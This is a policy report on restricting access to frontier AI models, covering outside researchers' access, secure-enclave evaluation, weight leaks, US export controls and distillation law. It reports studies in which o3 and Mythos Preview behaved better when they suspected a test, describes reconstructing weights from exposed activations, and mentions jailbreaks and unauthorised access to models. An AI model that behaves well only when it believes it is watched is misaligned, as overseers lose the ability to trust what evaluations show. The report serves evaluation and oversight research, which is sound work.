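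Attackers still seem to see a difference between restricted models and open ones. The virologists' platform went to great trouble to keep its access to American models, and the criminal group's main goal was an unreleased Claude model. Neither would be likely if a free download served them equally well. But stolen access has other attractions. It costs the thief nothing to run, whereas a large open model needs expensive processors, and it directs investigators towards someone else.

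Some attackers use both Claude and open models. The consultant in Mali used Claude to write the surveillance software, which ran a local model. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to program software for planning the jamming of air defences, and connected that software to a model on an internal network. In cases like these, open models replaced Claude for routine work but not for the difficult engineering, so losing Claude would still have slowed the projects.

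Governments can also turn to commercial hacking software. About 100 countries have bought it, up from 80 in 2023, according to the NCSC warning reported in SOFX's *NCSC CEO warns cybersecurity naivety must end* (2026). Tiers probably make the most difference to attackers who lack both the money to buy such tools and the skill to attack without them.

### How much time does restriction buy?

Suppose a company restricts access to a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Suppose also that an open-weight developer would need eight months to match it independently, but only five by copying from closed models. Restricting access would then give defenders five months, and preventing the copying would give them three more.

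Say there are 1,000 serious flaws that the restricted model can find, and that the defenders who have it fix $r$ of them a month. A fix protects people only once they install it, which takes another $d$ months. When an open model arrives after $T$ months, the number of flaws that attackers can still use is

$$1000 - r\,(T-d)$$

as long as $T$ is longer than $d$. If it isn't, all 1,000 remain.

| What defenders do | Flaws left after five months | After eight months |
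|---|---|---|
| Fix nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fix 100 a month, installed at once | 500 | 200 |
| Fix 100 a month, installed two months later | 700 | 400 |
| Fix 100 a month, installed six months later | 1,000 | 800 |

If people take two months to install updates, preventing the copying leaves attackers with 400 flaws instead of 700. If they take six months, the five months of restriction close no flaws before the open model arrives, though attackers still have to work without the model until then. Slow installation may even help attackers, since Anthropic describes criminals who hurry to exploit flaws that updates have just revealed.

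Who gets the model matters too, because people who find flaws but can't repair them don't raise $r$.

The five months also depend on the restriction holding. If there were a 10% chance each month that attackers gained lasting access to the model, the restriction would keep it from them for a little under four of the five months on average. A break-in that the company detects and ends within days would shorten the delay far less.

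Defenders did use some of the time in 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of late September, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, while attacks had not increased to match. The Record reports that the NCSC had also urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. But Dave Chismon, the agency's technology chief for architecture, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do, and he expected attacks to grow while automated defences caught up.

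The rise that followed in the autumn mostly involved weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. Restricting Mythos does very little to protect an organisation that leaves an old key exposed, because a much weaker model can find the key.

Delay probably helps less in biology. A software update can permanently remove a flaw within weeks, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine or treatment usually takes years, and nobody can prepare one for every possible pathogen. A five-month delay would mostly postpone the danger. That has some value, because nobody can use the model for an attack during those months, but the world may be hardly better protected than before once an open model has the same ability.

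## How much access do outside researchers need, and can they be given weights safely?

Outside researchers often need more access than an ordinary API provides, but they rarely need their own copy of the weights. They can test a model without its safeguards, fine-tune it and study its internal activity while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Giving out the weights of a model that is much more capable than open-weight models isn't safe, because nobody can undo a leak.

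### Matching access to the question

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to learn what access researchers relied on. For most tests of a model's abilities and safety, researchers needed only to prompt the model and read its answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. Research into how a model works internally needed much more access. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviour found only in the most capable models because they couldn't get enough access to those models.

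Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than *black-box* access, which only lets them send a model prompts and read its answers. *White-box* access also lets them see and change the model's weights and inner workings, and *grey-box* access shows them some of these.

| What researchers want to know | What they need |
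|---|---|
| How the model treats ordinary users | The public version, kept unchanged long enough to test |
| What it could do if its safeguards failed | A version that doesn't refuse, with the classifiers switched off |
| Whether it has abilities that prompts don't bring out | Fine-tuning |
| Whether it suspects a test | Full reasoning traces, and the ability to edit them |
| What it represents internally but doesn't write down | Its *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text), and the ability to change them |
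| Where a behaviour came from | Training data, earlier versions and related models |

Black-box access suits research on how a model treats ordinary users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the results match how the system behaves in practice. Someone studying only the weights could miss the effect of the provider's filters.

Black-box testing is much weaker at showing that a model is safe. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answered a million such prompts a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Some failures also appear only with odd inputs that random testing rarely reaches. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input bring the model closer to failing and use those changes to search for failures.

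Even a little extra access can help. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 3% of the time. A researcher who estimated that rate by asking the question 1,000 times would typically be off by about half a percentage point, while an API that shows probabilities gives the figure in one request. Using probabilities this way works only for short answers.

If a model refuses 100 questions about pathogens, researchers can't tell whether it could have answered them, so they need a version that doesn't refuse to measure dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning can expose abilities that even this version doesn't show. If a model's score on a difficult subject jumps from 20% to 70% after training on 50 examples, most of the knowledge must already have been in the model, because 50 examples are too few to teach it.

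Full reasoning traces matter most for research on deception, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer couldn't repeat this experiment because it involves editing the model's reasoning.

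A model can also suspect a test without writing so. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed suspicion in 0.8% of cases, but the activations showed unwritten suspicion in 6.5%. To find such a signal, researchers can give the model some prompts that look like tests and others that look like real work, and record its activations $h$ each time. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $v$. For a new prompt, the score $h \cdot v$ is high if the model is processing it much as it processed the tests. Researchers can then remove the signal and let the model carry on:

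$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

If the model behaves worse with $h'$ than with $h$, its good behaviour probably depended partly on treating the prompt as a possible test. Anthropic suppressed signals of this kind in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some forms of misbehaviour increased. The method can give misleading results, because $v$ may capture something else the test prompts share, such as a stilted style. Outside researchers can't check for this without access to the activations.

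### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

AI Lab Watch's 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023. METR had much more access by early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including full reasoning traces, and private information about how they used and monitored AI.

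Access to internal activity has lagged behind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as "highly limited" and says that third-party access still depends on developers' discretion. Evaluators also get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which is enough time to run existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones. The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

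Developers can share some useful information with almost no downside. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This revealed no secrets, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks evaluators need at least a model's full reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with reduced safeguards. It also wants outsiders to get whatever access the developer's own testers had. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the Mythos Preview figures support its case, because an evaluator who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of the suspicion that Anthropic found.

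### Four ways to provide deep access

| Arrangement | What researchers can study | What could leak | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended research API | Behaviour without safeguards, probabilities, fine-tuning, selected activations | Training data for a copy, design details, and weights if the API reveals too many activations | Yes, but researchers keep what they have saved |
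| Work on the developer's premises | Almost everything, including code and training data | What visitors remember or smuggle out | Yes, but they keep what they have learned |
| Secure computing environment | Anything that approved code can calculate | The approved results, or more if the code or hardware has a flaw | Yes |
| Transferred copy under contract | Everything about the model itself | The whole model | No |

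*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of different kinds of access, with help from developers, evaluators and security specialists. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest and sending prompts as among the least risky. The ratings are expert judgements from a project that Google supported, and the paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical.

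**An extended research API** is the easiest arrangement to offer widely. Bucknall and Trager recommend one that keeps old versions available, shows output probabilities, allows fine-tuning and includes families of related models. Adding activations makes it much more useful but also more dangerous. Many steps inside a model, like its last layer, multiply a list of numbers by a grid of weights. If the API reveals both the list and the result, a researcher with enough of these pairs can in principle solve for the whole grid. A list of 4,096 numbers requires 4,096 independent pairs, and each token of text supplies one pair, so a single long document might be enough. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing such products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights, even though the API never displays them. A safer API would do the calculation itself and return only the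 result, such as the score $h \cdot v$.

Working on the developer's premises gives researchers more freedom to follow up on unexpected findings. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. Visitors could leave knowing trade secrets, but so can a developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. The bigger drawbacks are that visits are expensive and few research groups will ever be invited.

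**A secure computing environment** lets researchers run their code on the weights without receiving a copy. It can use a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a built-in key. The developer checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program before releasing the key to the weights, and the researcher does the same before releasing the key to the test questions. When the program finishes, each side receives only the agreed results.

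*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google had tried double-blind evaluation in a pilot. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American auditing institute, tested it with unpublished prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. Hiding the prompts and responses stops a developer from training a model on the test questions. A similar trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024 used only GPT-2, an old public model, and public data.

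Google's pilot tested a small model's answers, though, and not its internal activity. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has shown that an enclave can also handle activations, using GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that encryption slowed the work by 33% to 38%. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, but they published detailed timings. One job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool that reads activations, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and encryption together. Reading the activations therefore added about 1.1 seconds, and encryption added about 0.6. Neither Google's pilot nor Pour Demain's test let outsiders study the internal activity of a secret model, which is what Apollo Research and others are asking for.

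Someone also has to control what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes limits on exports and an interface that shows useful signals but not the raw weights. Suppose each project may export 10 megabytes. A model the size of GLM-5.1 fills 744 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so exporting all its weights would take 74,400 projects. But 10 megabytes can hold about 300 reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens each, or a full description of the model's design, so the developer would still need to check any text that leaves.

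Enclaves also slow exploratory work. If someone has to approve every program, a researcher who notices something odd can't look closer right away. Practising on a stand-in first helps. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes an evaluation in which the evaluator learned from mock data before analysing a developer's private training data. For research on a model's internals, a small open-weight model could serve the same purpose.

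### Why a copy of the weights is different

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. The weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had no technical means of controlling what happened to the copies it had shared.

The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview could use the model only while Anthropic's systems kept responding to its requests. If the group had downloaded the weights, it could have kept using the model after Anthropic discovered the intrusion. It could also have fine-tuned away the refusals, read every reasoning trace and seen the full output probabilities, which are ideal for distillation. A leak of the weights therefore removes every other tier of restrictions for anyone who gets a copy.

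Even if a contract requires researchers to delete the weights and pay damages for a leak, the developer can't verify that no other copy exists or undo a leak. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If 30 laboratories each had a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak within three years would be about 60%.

Better security would lower that figure, but dangerous models need a great deal of it. According to the security company Irregular, the American research organisation RAND defines five security levels and recommends the top two for models whose theft would pose significant risks. Those two levels are designed to withstand attacks by states, and few university departments could protect a model that well.

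Giving researchers a copy of a model's weights is easier to justify when open-weight models can already do the same things, since a leak would then give attackers little. For this reason, developers could share models that are a few years old. Kembery and colleagues warn that attackers might use an unprotected older model to help them jailbreak its successors, so the developer would need to test for that first.

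### What restricting access costs science

Hosted models change and disappear, which makes results hard to reproduce. For example, once OpenAI retires its August 2025 version of GPT-5 from the standard API, other researchers won't be able to repeat experiments on it there. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that most developers weren't open enough about changes to their models and the filters around them. If a model refuses more often in June than in May, an outsider can't tell whether the model changed or only the filter did. Keeping old versions available to researchers would solve much of this without releasing weights.

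Researchers can study open-weight models instead, which is good enough for many questions about how language models work. But it doesn't show whether the strongest closed models have the same faults. Kembery and colleagues add that delay may be harmful, because safety researchers could be learning from today's models before more dangerous ones arrive.

Voluntary access also lets developers choose who examines their models. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had worked with the company before. Harrington and Vermeulen note that developers can favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat.

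METR's 2026 report shows how this affects even a cooperative arrangement. Companies could leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the release of their private information, so readers can't know whether another company joined and then withdrew. Participants could also remove private details from the report. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relationships with companies influenced such decisions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because an evaluator that faced the same pressures and disclosed less would look more independent.

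### When research looks like copying

A researcher who sends 5,000 test questions 20 times each makes 100,000 automated requests, many of them nearly identical. Some may prompt the model for detailed reasoning or for things it should refuse. To a provider, this can look like distillation, misuse or both. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers may suspend researchers' accounts for such work and that few offered a proper way to appeal.

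If a provider secretly altered its answers to suspected copiers, researchers mistaken for copiers could unknowingly publish false results. A similar problem arises when a provider shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the summary may omit a sentence about the possibility that the model is being tested.

Registering researchers would prevent many false alarms. A provider could exempt a known university account from its traffic limits and show it full reasoning traces. But a provider that knows which accounts belong to researchers can also treat them better than other users. Researchers who evaluate models should therefore repeat some tests from ordinary accounts, and the terms of service should allow them to do so anonymously.

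Rules against copying can also prevent researchers from checking one another's work. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and forbid them to log answers in bulk. These rules make sense because a few thousand good transcripts can help train another model. But if an evaluator deletes its transcripts, nobody can check whether it scored them fairly. A neutral archive could keep an encrypted copy and let other researchers reanalyse it in a secure environment. A leak would still be possible, but much less likely than if every evaluator kept its own files.

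### Legal protection and independent gatekeepers

Researchers who test a model's safeguards may break its terms of service. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists contract and copyright claims among the legal risks researchers face. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people for good-faith research. Harrington and Vermeulen found that existing safe harbours may be too weak to stop legal worries from discouraging research.

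A useful safe harbour would cover account bans as well as lawsuits, because a ban can end a project long before any case reaches court. It would also need conditions that someone trying to copy the model couldn't easily meet. Researchers could describe their project in advance, agree not to train a competing model on the model's answers, and report dangerous findings to the developer before publishing them. A dishonest company could still pose as a research group, so the provider should be able to investigate suspicious accounts. But the provider should have to give a reason and offer a quick appeal before cutting off a researcher permanently.

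Legal protection doesn't give anyone access to activations or a model without safeguards. To provide this access, Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independent body to run a structured access programme for researchers. The body could judge whether a project was worthwhile and the team competent, and the developer could object on specific security grounds. As a partial precedent from social media, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied private viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion without seeing the data.

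Such a body could start with Apollo Research's simple rule that internal and external testers get equal access. If a company's own staff had suppressed a model's awareness that it was being tested, approved outsiders could do the same. The company would already have built the tools, so the extra cost would mostly be security and support. But a developer that did little internal testing could give outsiders little access, and might even avoid building a good tool because it would have to share it. The body would therefore also need to set its own minimum requirements.

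The body would also need its own funding. If developers paid for it directly, it could face the same pressure to keep them happy that METR describes. And a company that joined voluntarily could leave as soon as the body admitted a researcher the company didn't want.

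## What have governments done, and what do policy proposals ask for?

The main American and European laws in force require large developers to manage risks or to publish how they do so, but let the companies decide which customers may use which AI model. The exception came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models for almost three weeks.

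| Measure | Status | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, a White House memo on distillation | US policy since 23 April 2026 | None directly |
| Executive order on advanced AI | In force since 2 June 2026 | Developers may give the government early access |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | No foreign users without a licence |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, but signing the code is voluntary | Risk management, with staged access as one option |
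| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill, through a House committee in April 2026 | Would name copiers and allow sanctions |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bill, through the House in January 2026 | Would extend export controls to remote use |
| Bill on distillation guidance | Bill, announced in October 2026 | Would give companies federal advice |

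### The White House memo on distillation

NSTM-4 is a memo to US government departments from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it commits the government to telling American AI companies what it knows about copiers and their tactics, helping the companies coordinate with each other, developing best practices with them, and "explor[ing] a range of measures" against the foreign companies responsible.

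According to The Next Web, the memo is a policy statement that doesn't bind any company or announce sanctions. It is more careful than some later American statements. Asia Times quotes it as acknowledging that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals.

The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September is also consistent with the promise to share information.

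*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the government should also address copiers' access to advanced chips. That would probably do little against simple distillation, which needs few chips. It could matter much more for training a base model and for the long reinforcement learning that follows distillation.

### Early access for the government

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary review. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order says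 it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Company programmes have been slowest to reach small defenders like these.

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but showed it only to participating companies. According to people who had seen it, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term (Axios, *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the review, the developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model and log who uses it.

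The framework excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, so the government reviews only models that their developers can still change or withdraw. The exemption spares smaller developers and avoids a constitutional dispute over publishing weights, but it makes the framework a poor defence against misuse once open models catch up with closed ones.

Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough threshold for computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the government will want to review their model. This would tell attackers very little and help developers that weren't invited to the meetings.

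Another presidential memorandum from June, NSPM-11, affects a company's power to withdraw access, which is one of the main advantages of a hosted model. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum orders the protection of frontier models from distillation. It also requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or changing an AI system that American forces depend on.

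### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

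The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, found a way past Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that weren't unique to Fable. An outside laboratory could probably have settled much of this in a few days by giving the jailbroken Fable and a rival public model the same tasks.

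On 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to some security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable the next day.

The legal basis was unusual. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered foreigners from every country.

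The order also treated using a model through an API as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

The government does have a plausible argument. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks an answer containing the means of a cyberattack might qualify. This would justify keeping such answers from foreigners, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop those answers. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed jailbreak.

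### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, describes the arrangement as licensing in all but name. Conner had made the argument in detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but the order may have influenced its decision by showing what the government could do to a company that refused a request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model widely.

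Critics with different politics agree. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, calls the order against Anthropic the mandatory approval system that the executive order had disclaimed. A separate Just Security article argues that any permit system needs statutory backing and that courts would quickly block one without it.

"Licensing" is accurate for June, since Anthropic needed a licence. It is harder to say whether the word describes the present system, because the framework is secret and the argument rests on only two companies' experience. A proper licensing system would include published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Developers seem to need approval without having any of these protections, which is in some ways worse than an open licensing system.

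The government's best defence is that it has to act quickly, because officials can't spend a year writing a rule if a newly released model really can help people break into hospital computer systems. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to attach conditions, such as mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It worries that a president could use secret rules to favour some groups over others, for example by giving one political party early access to a model and refusing the other, or by holding back a company while approving its rival. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for a government power to block dangerous models, but he wanted it to be based on outside assessments and to include protection against arbitrary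 decisions.

### What the statutes and codes require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code calls for them to assess serious risks and keep them acceptable, and it lists staged access as one possible measure. A developer might limit an API to vetted users, widen access as it learns from monitoring, or hold back the weights at first. Developers choose which measures to use, but the EU can question whether those measures are enough.

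California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased model weights. With each new frontier model, they must publish any general restrictions on its use. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law doesn't require companies to restrict access, but California can fine a company up to $1 million if it breaks a promise in its framework to give a model only to vetted users. This gives cautious companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

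New York's RAISE Act will similarly require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It won't create tiers of users either.

All three focus much more on the model than on its customers. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that computing thresholds count only the computation used in training. A developer can get better results from the same model by running it for longer on a problem or having it make many attempts, without raising the count.

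### Bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would give the US government 180 days to identify foreign companies that copy American models and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the copiers. Officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to listed companies. The president could also freeze a company's property in the US, but wouldn't have to. According to Just Security, this discretion is useful in negotiation because the US could hold off if a company stopped copying.

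The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model-theft bill on 22 April. Just Security said Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The model-theft bill wasn't yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

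The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of items that already need an export licence. It is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud, but it could also cover an AI model if the department classed the model as a controlled item. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 (Caixin Global, 2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. The bill weakens the legal case for the June order, because Congress would have little need to grant a power that the department already had.

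A bipartisan bill announced on 22 October would have the federal government write guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). A House bill from July goes much further and would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

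### Four proposals for deciding who gets access

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a restriction | How it works in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers (MAIAM) | An independent evaluation body | The system's abilities, autonomy, field, purpose and safety | Identity checks, logs and revocation; no public weights in the top tier |
| Customer identification | Cloud and API providers, under a legal duty | Who the customer is, or how much they use | Providers keep records and refuse service |
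| Limits while a model runs | Providers, under rules from a regulator | What the model is doing, or how much computing it uses | Software blocks, slows or records the work |
| Evidence-based access decisions | The developer, under a published procedure | Tests of what each kind of user can do with each kind of access | The developer's own commitments |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* divides AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone could use the first anonymously. The second would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as the systems become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the third. A system would get the highest tier that any of four ratings indicates:

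$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\, T_{\text{autonomy}},\, T_{\text{field}},\, T_{\text{use and safety}})$$

If a company sold a frontier model as a maths tutor for children, its purpose would suggest Tier 1 and its abilities Tier 3, so it would go in Tier 3. This stops companies from escaping the rules by choosing an innocent label. But because the highest rating decides the tier, a single mistaken rating can put a system in too high a tier. If a system belongs in Tier 2 on all four ratings, and each rating has an independent 10% chance of coming out too high, there is a 34% chance that the system is placed too high.

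MAIAM is also hard to apply to a case like Fable and Mythos, which are the same model behind different safeguards. If the evaluators rate the model alone, both belong in Tier 3 and the public loses access to Fable. If they rate the model with its safeguards, the decision depends on how easily someone can get past them, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. An independent body would be better placed than either to judge this, but it would have to do so again whenever someone found a new jailbreak.

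Customer identification is an idea borrowed from banking. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari discusses, want the US to make cloud companies check who is renting large amounts of computing power for advanced AI. These checks are manageable for training, which involves a few large customers and long jobs. Ansari points out that API use is much harder to check because it consists of vast numbers of small, automated requests.

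A spending threshold would exempt small customers from identity checks, but copiers could stay under it by using many accounts. If the law required a check for anyone who spends $1,000 a month, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February could together spend almost $24 million a month without one. At Opus 5.5 list prices, this would buy about 1.2 trillion output tokens. The requirement would therefore have to cover linked accounts and resellers, and resellers would have to check their own customers' identities.

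Limits applied while a model is running could stop misuse that an identity check misses. For example, a regulator might cap the computing power an unvetted customer can use on one security task. OpenAI's distillation experiment suggests this could help, because the student model trained on full traces was much worse at exploiting software flaws when it had a smaller token allowance. But the cap would also stop honest programmers from running long jobs, and a patient attacker could get around it by splitting up the work.

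Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking and controlling models in use, and judged that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Controls inside a model also fail if someone fine-tunes them away, though controls on the platform around it can survive fine-tuning. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed with five, so the ratings are informed estimates.

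Kembery and Reed's evidence-based approach is the most precise of the four proposals, since testing could show, for example, that fine-tuning adds danger while output probabilities don't. But it relies on the developer to keep its commitments. Combining the proposals would work better than using any one alone. Developers could produce the evidence, an outside body could check it, and providers could apply identity checks and running limits where the evidence showed a need.

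### Is unauthorised distillation illegal?

Copying a model usually breaks a contract, because providers' terms forbid it. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the customer on record may be a reseller's shell company with no money. The provider would also struggle to prove its loss, since many copiers paid for the model's answers.

Copyright offers even less protection, because American law covers works by human authors, not by models. AI companies are also in an awkward position, since many trained their models on other people's writing without permission. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that ownership of the data in AI systems is a fraught question.

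Trade-secret law fits some cases better. It forbids getting secrets by misrepresentation, which might cover someone who used false accounts to extract hidden reasoning. But it allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they acquired lawfully, and an answer sold to millions of customers is hardly secret. Still, in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes with a bot could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could try a similar argument about answers collected in bulk, but this would be a new use of the law.

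Fraud is the simplest charge, because using stolen cards and false identities is illegal regardless of who owns the model's answers. But most of the people responsible are in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so supporters of H.R. 8283 want sanctions.

That bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports critics' objection that private companies write those terms and can change them at any time. When OpenAI banned the use of its models as graders in November, for example, such a law might have immediately made that use grounds for federal sanctions. Critics would limit the law to cases that combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction.

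This would be a much clearer rule, and it would not restrict ordinary distillation. But it could miss a company like SenseTime, which bought transcripts from other people. Congress could cover such purchases by including buyers who know the seller got the data through fraud. The critics also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. This seems reasonable, given the advisory's odd claims about which models DeepSeek copied and when.

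### Can competing companies share what they know?

A copier who spreads their activity across four providers is easier to detect if those providers share information, but competition law makes companies wary of doing so. Just Security reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared only limited information because they are unsure what the law allows. Narrow sharing about security would probably survive in court, according to Just Security, but that offers little reassurance to company lawyers who have to approve each exchange.

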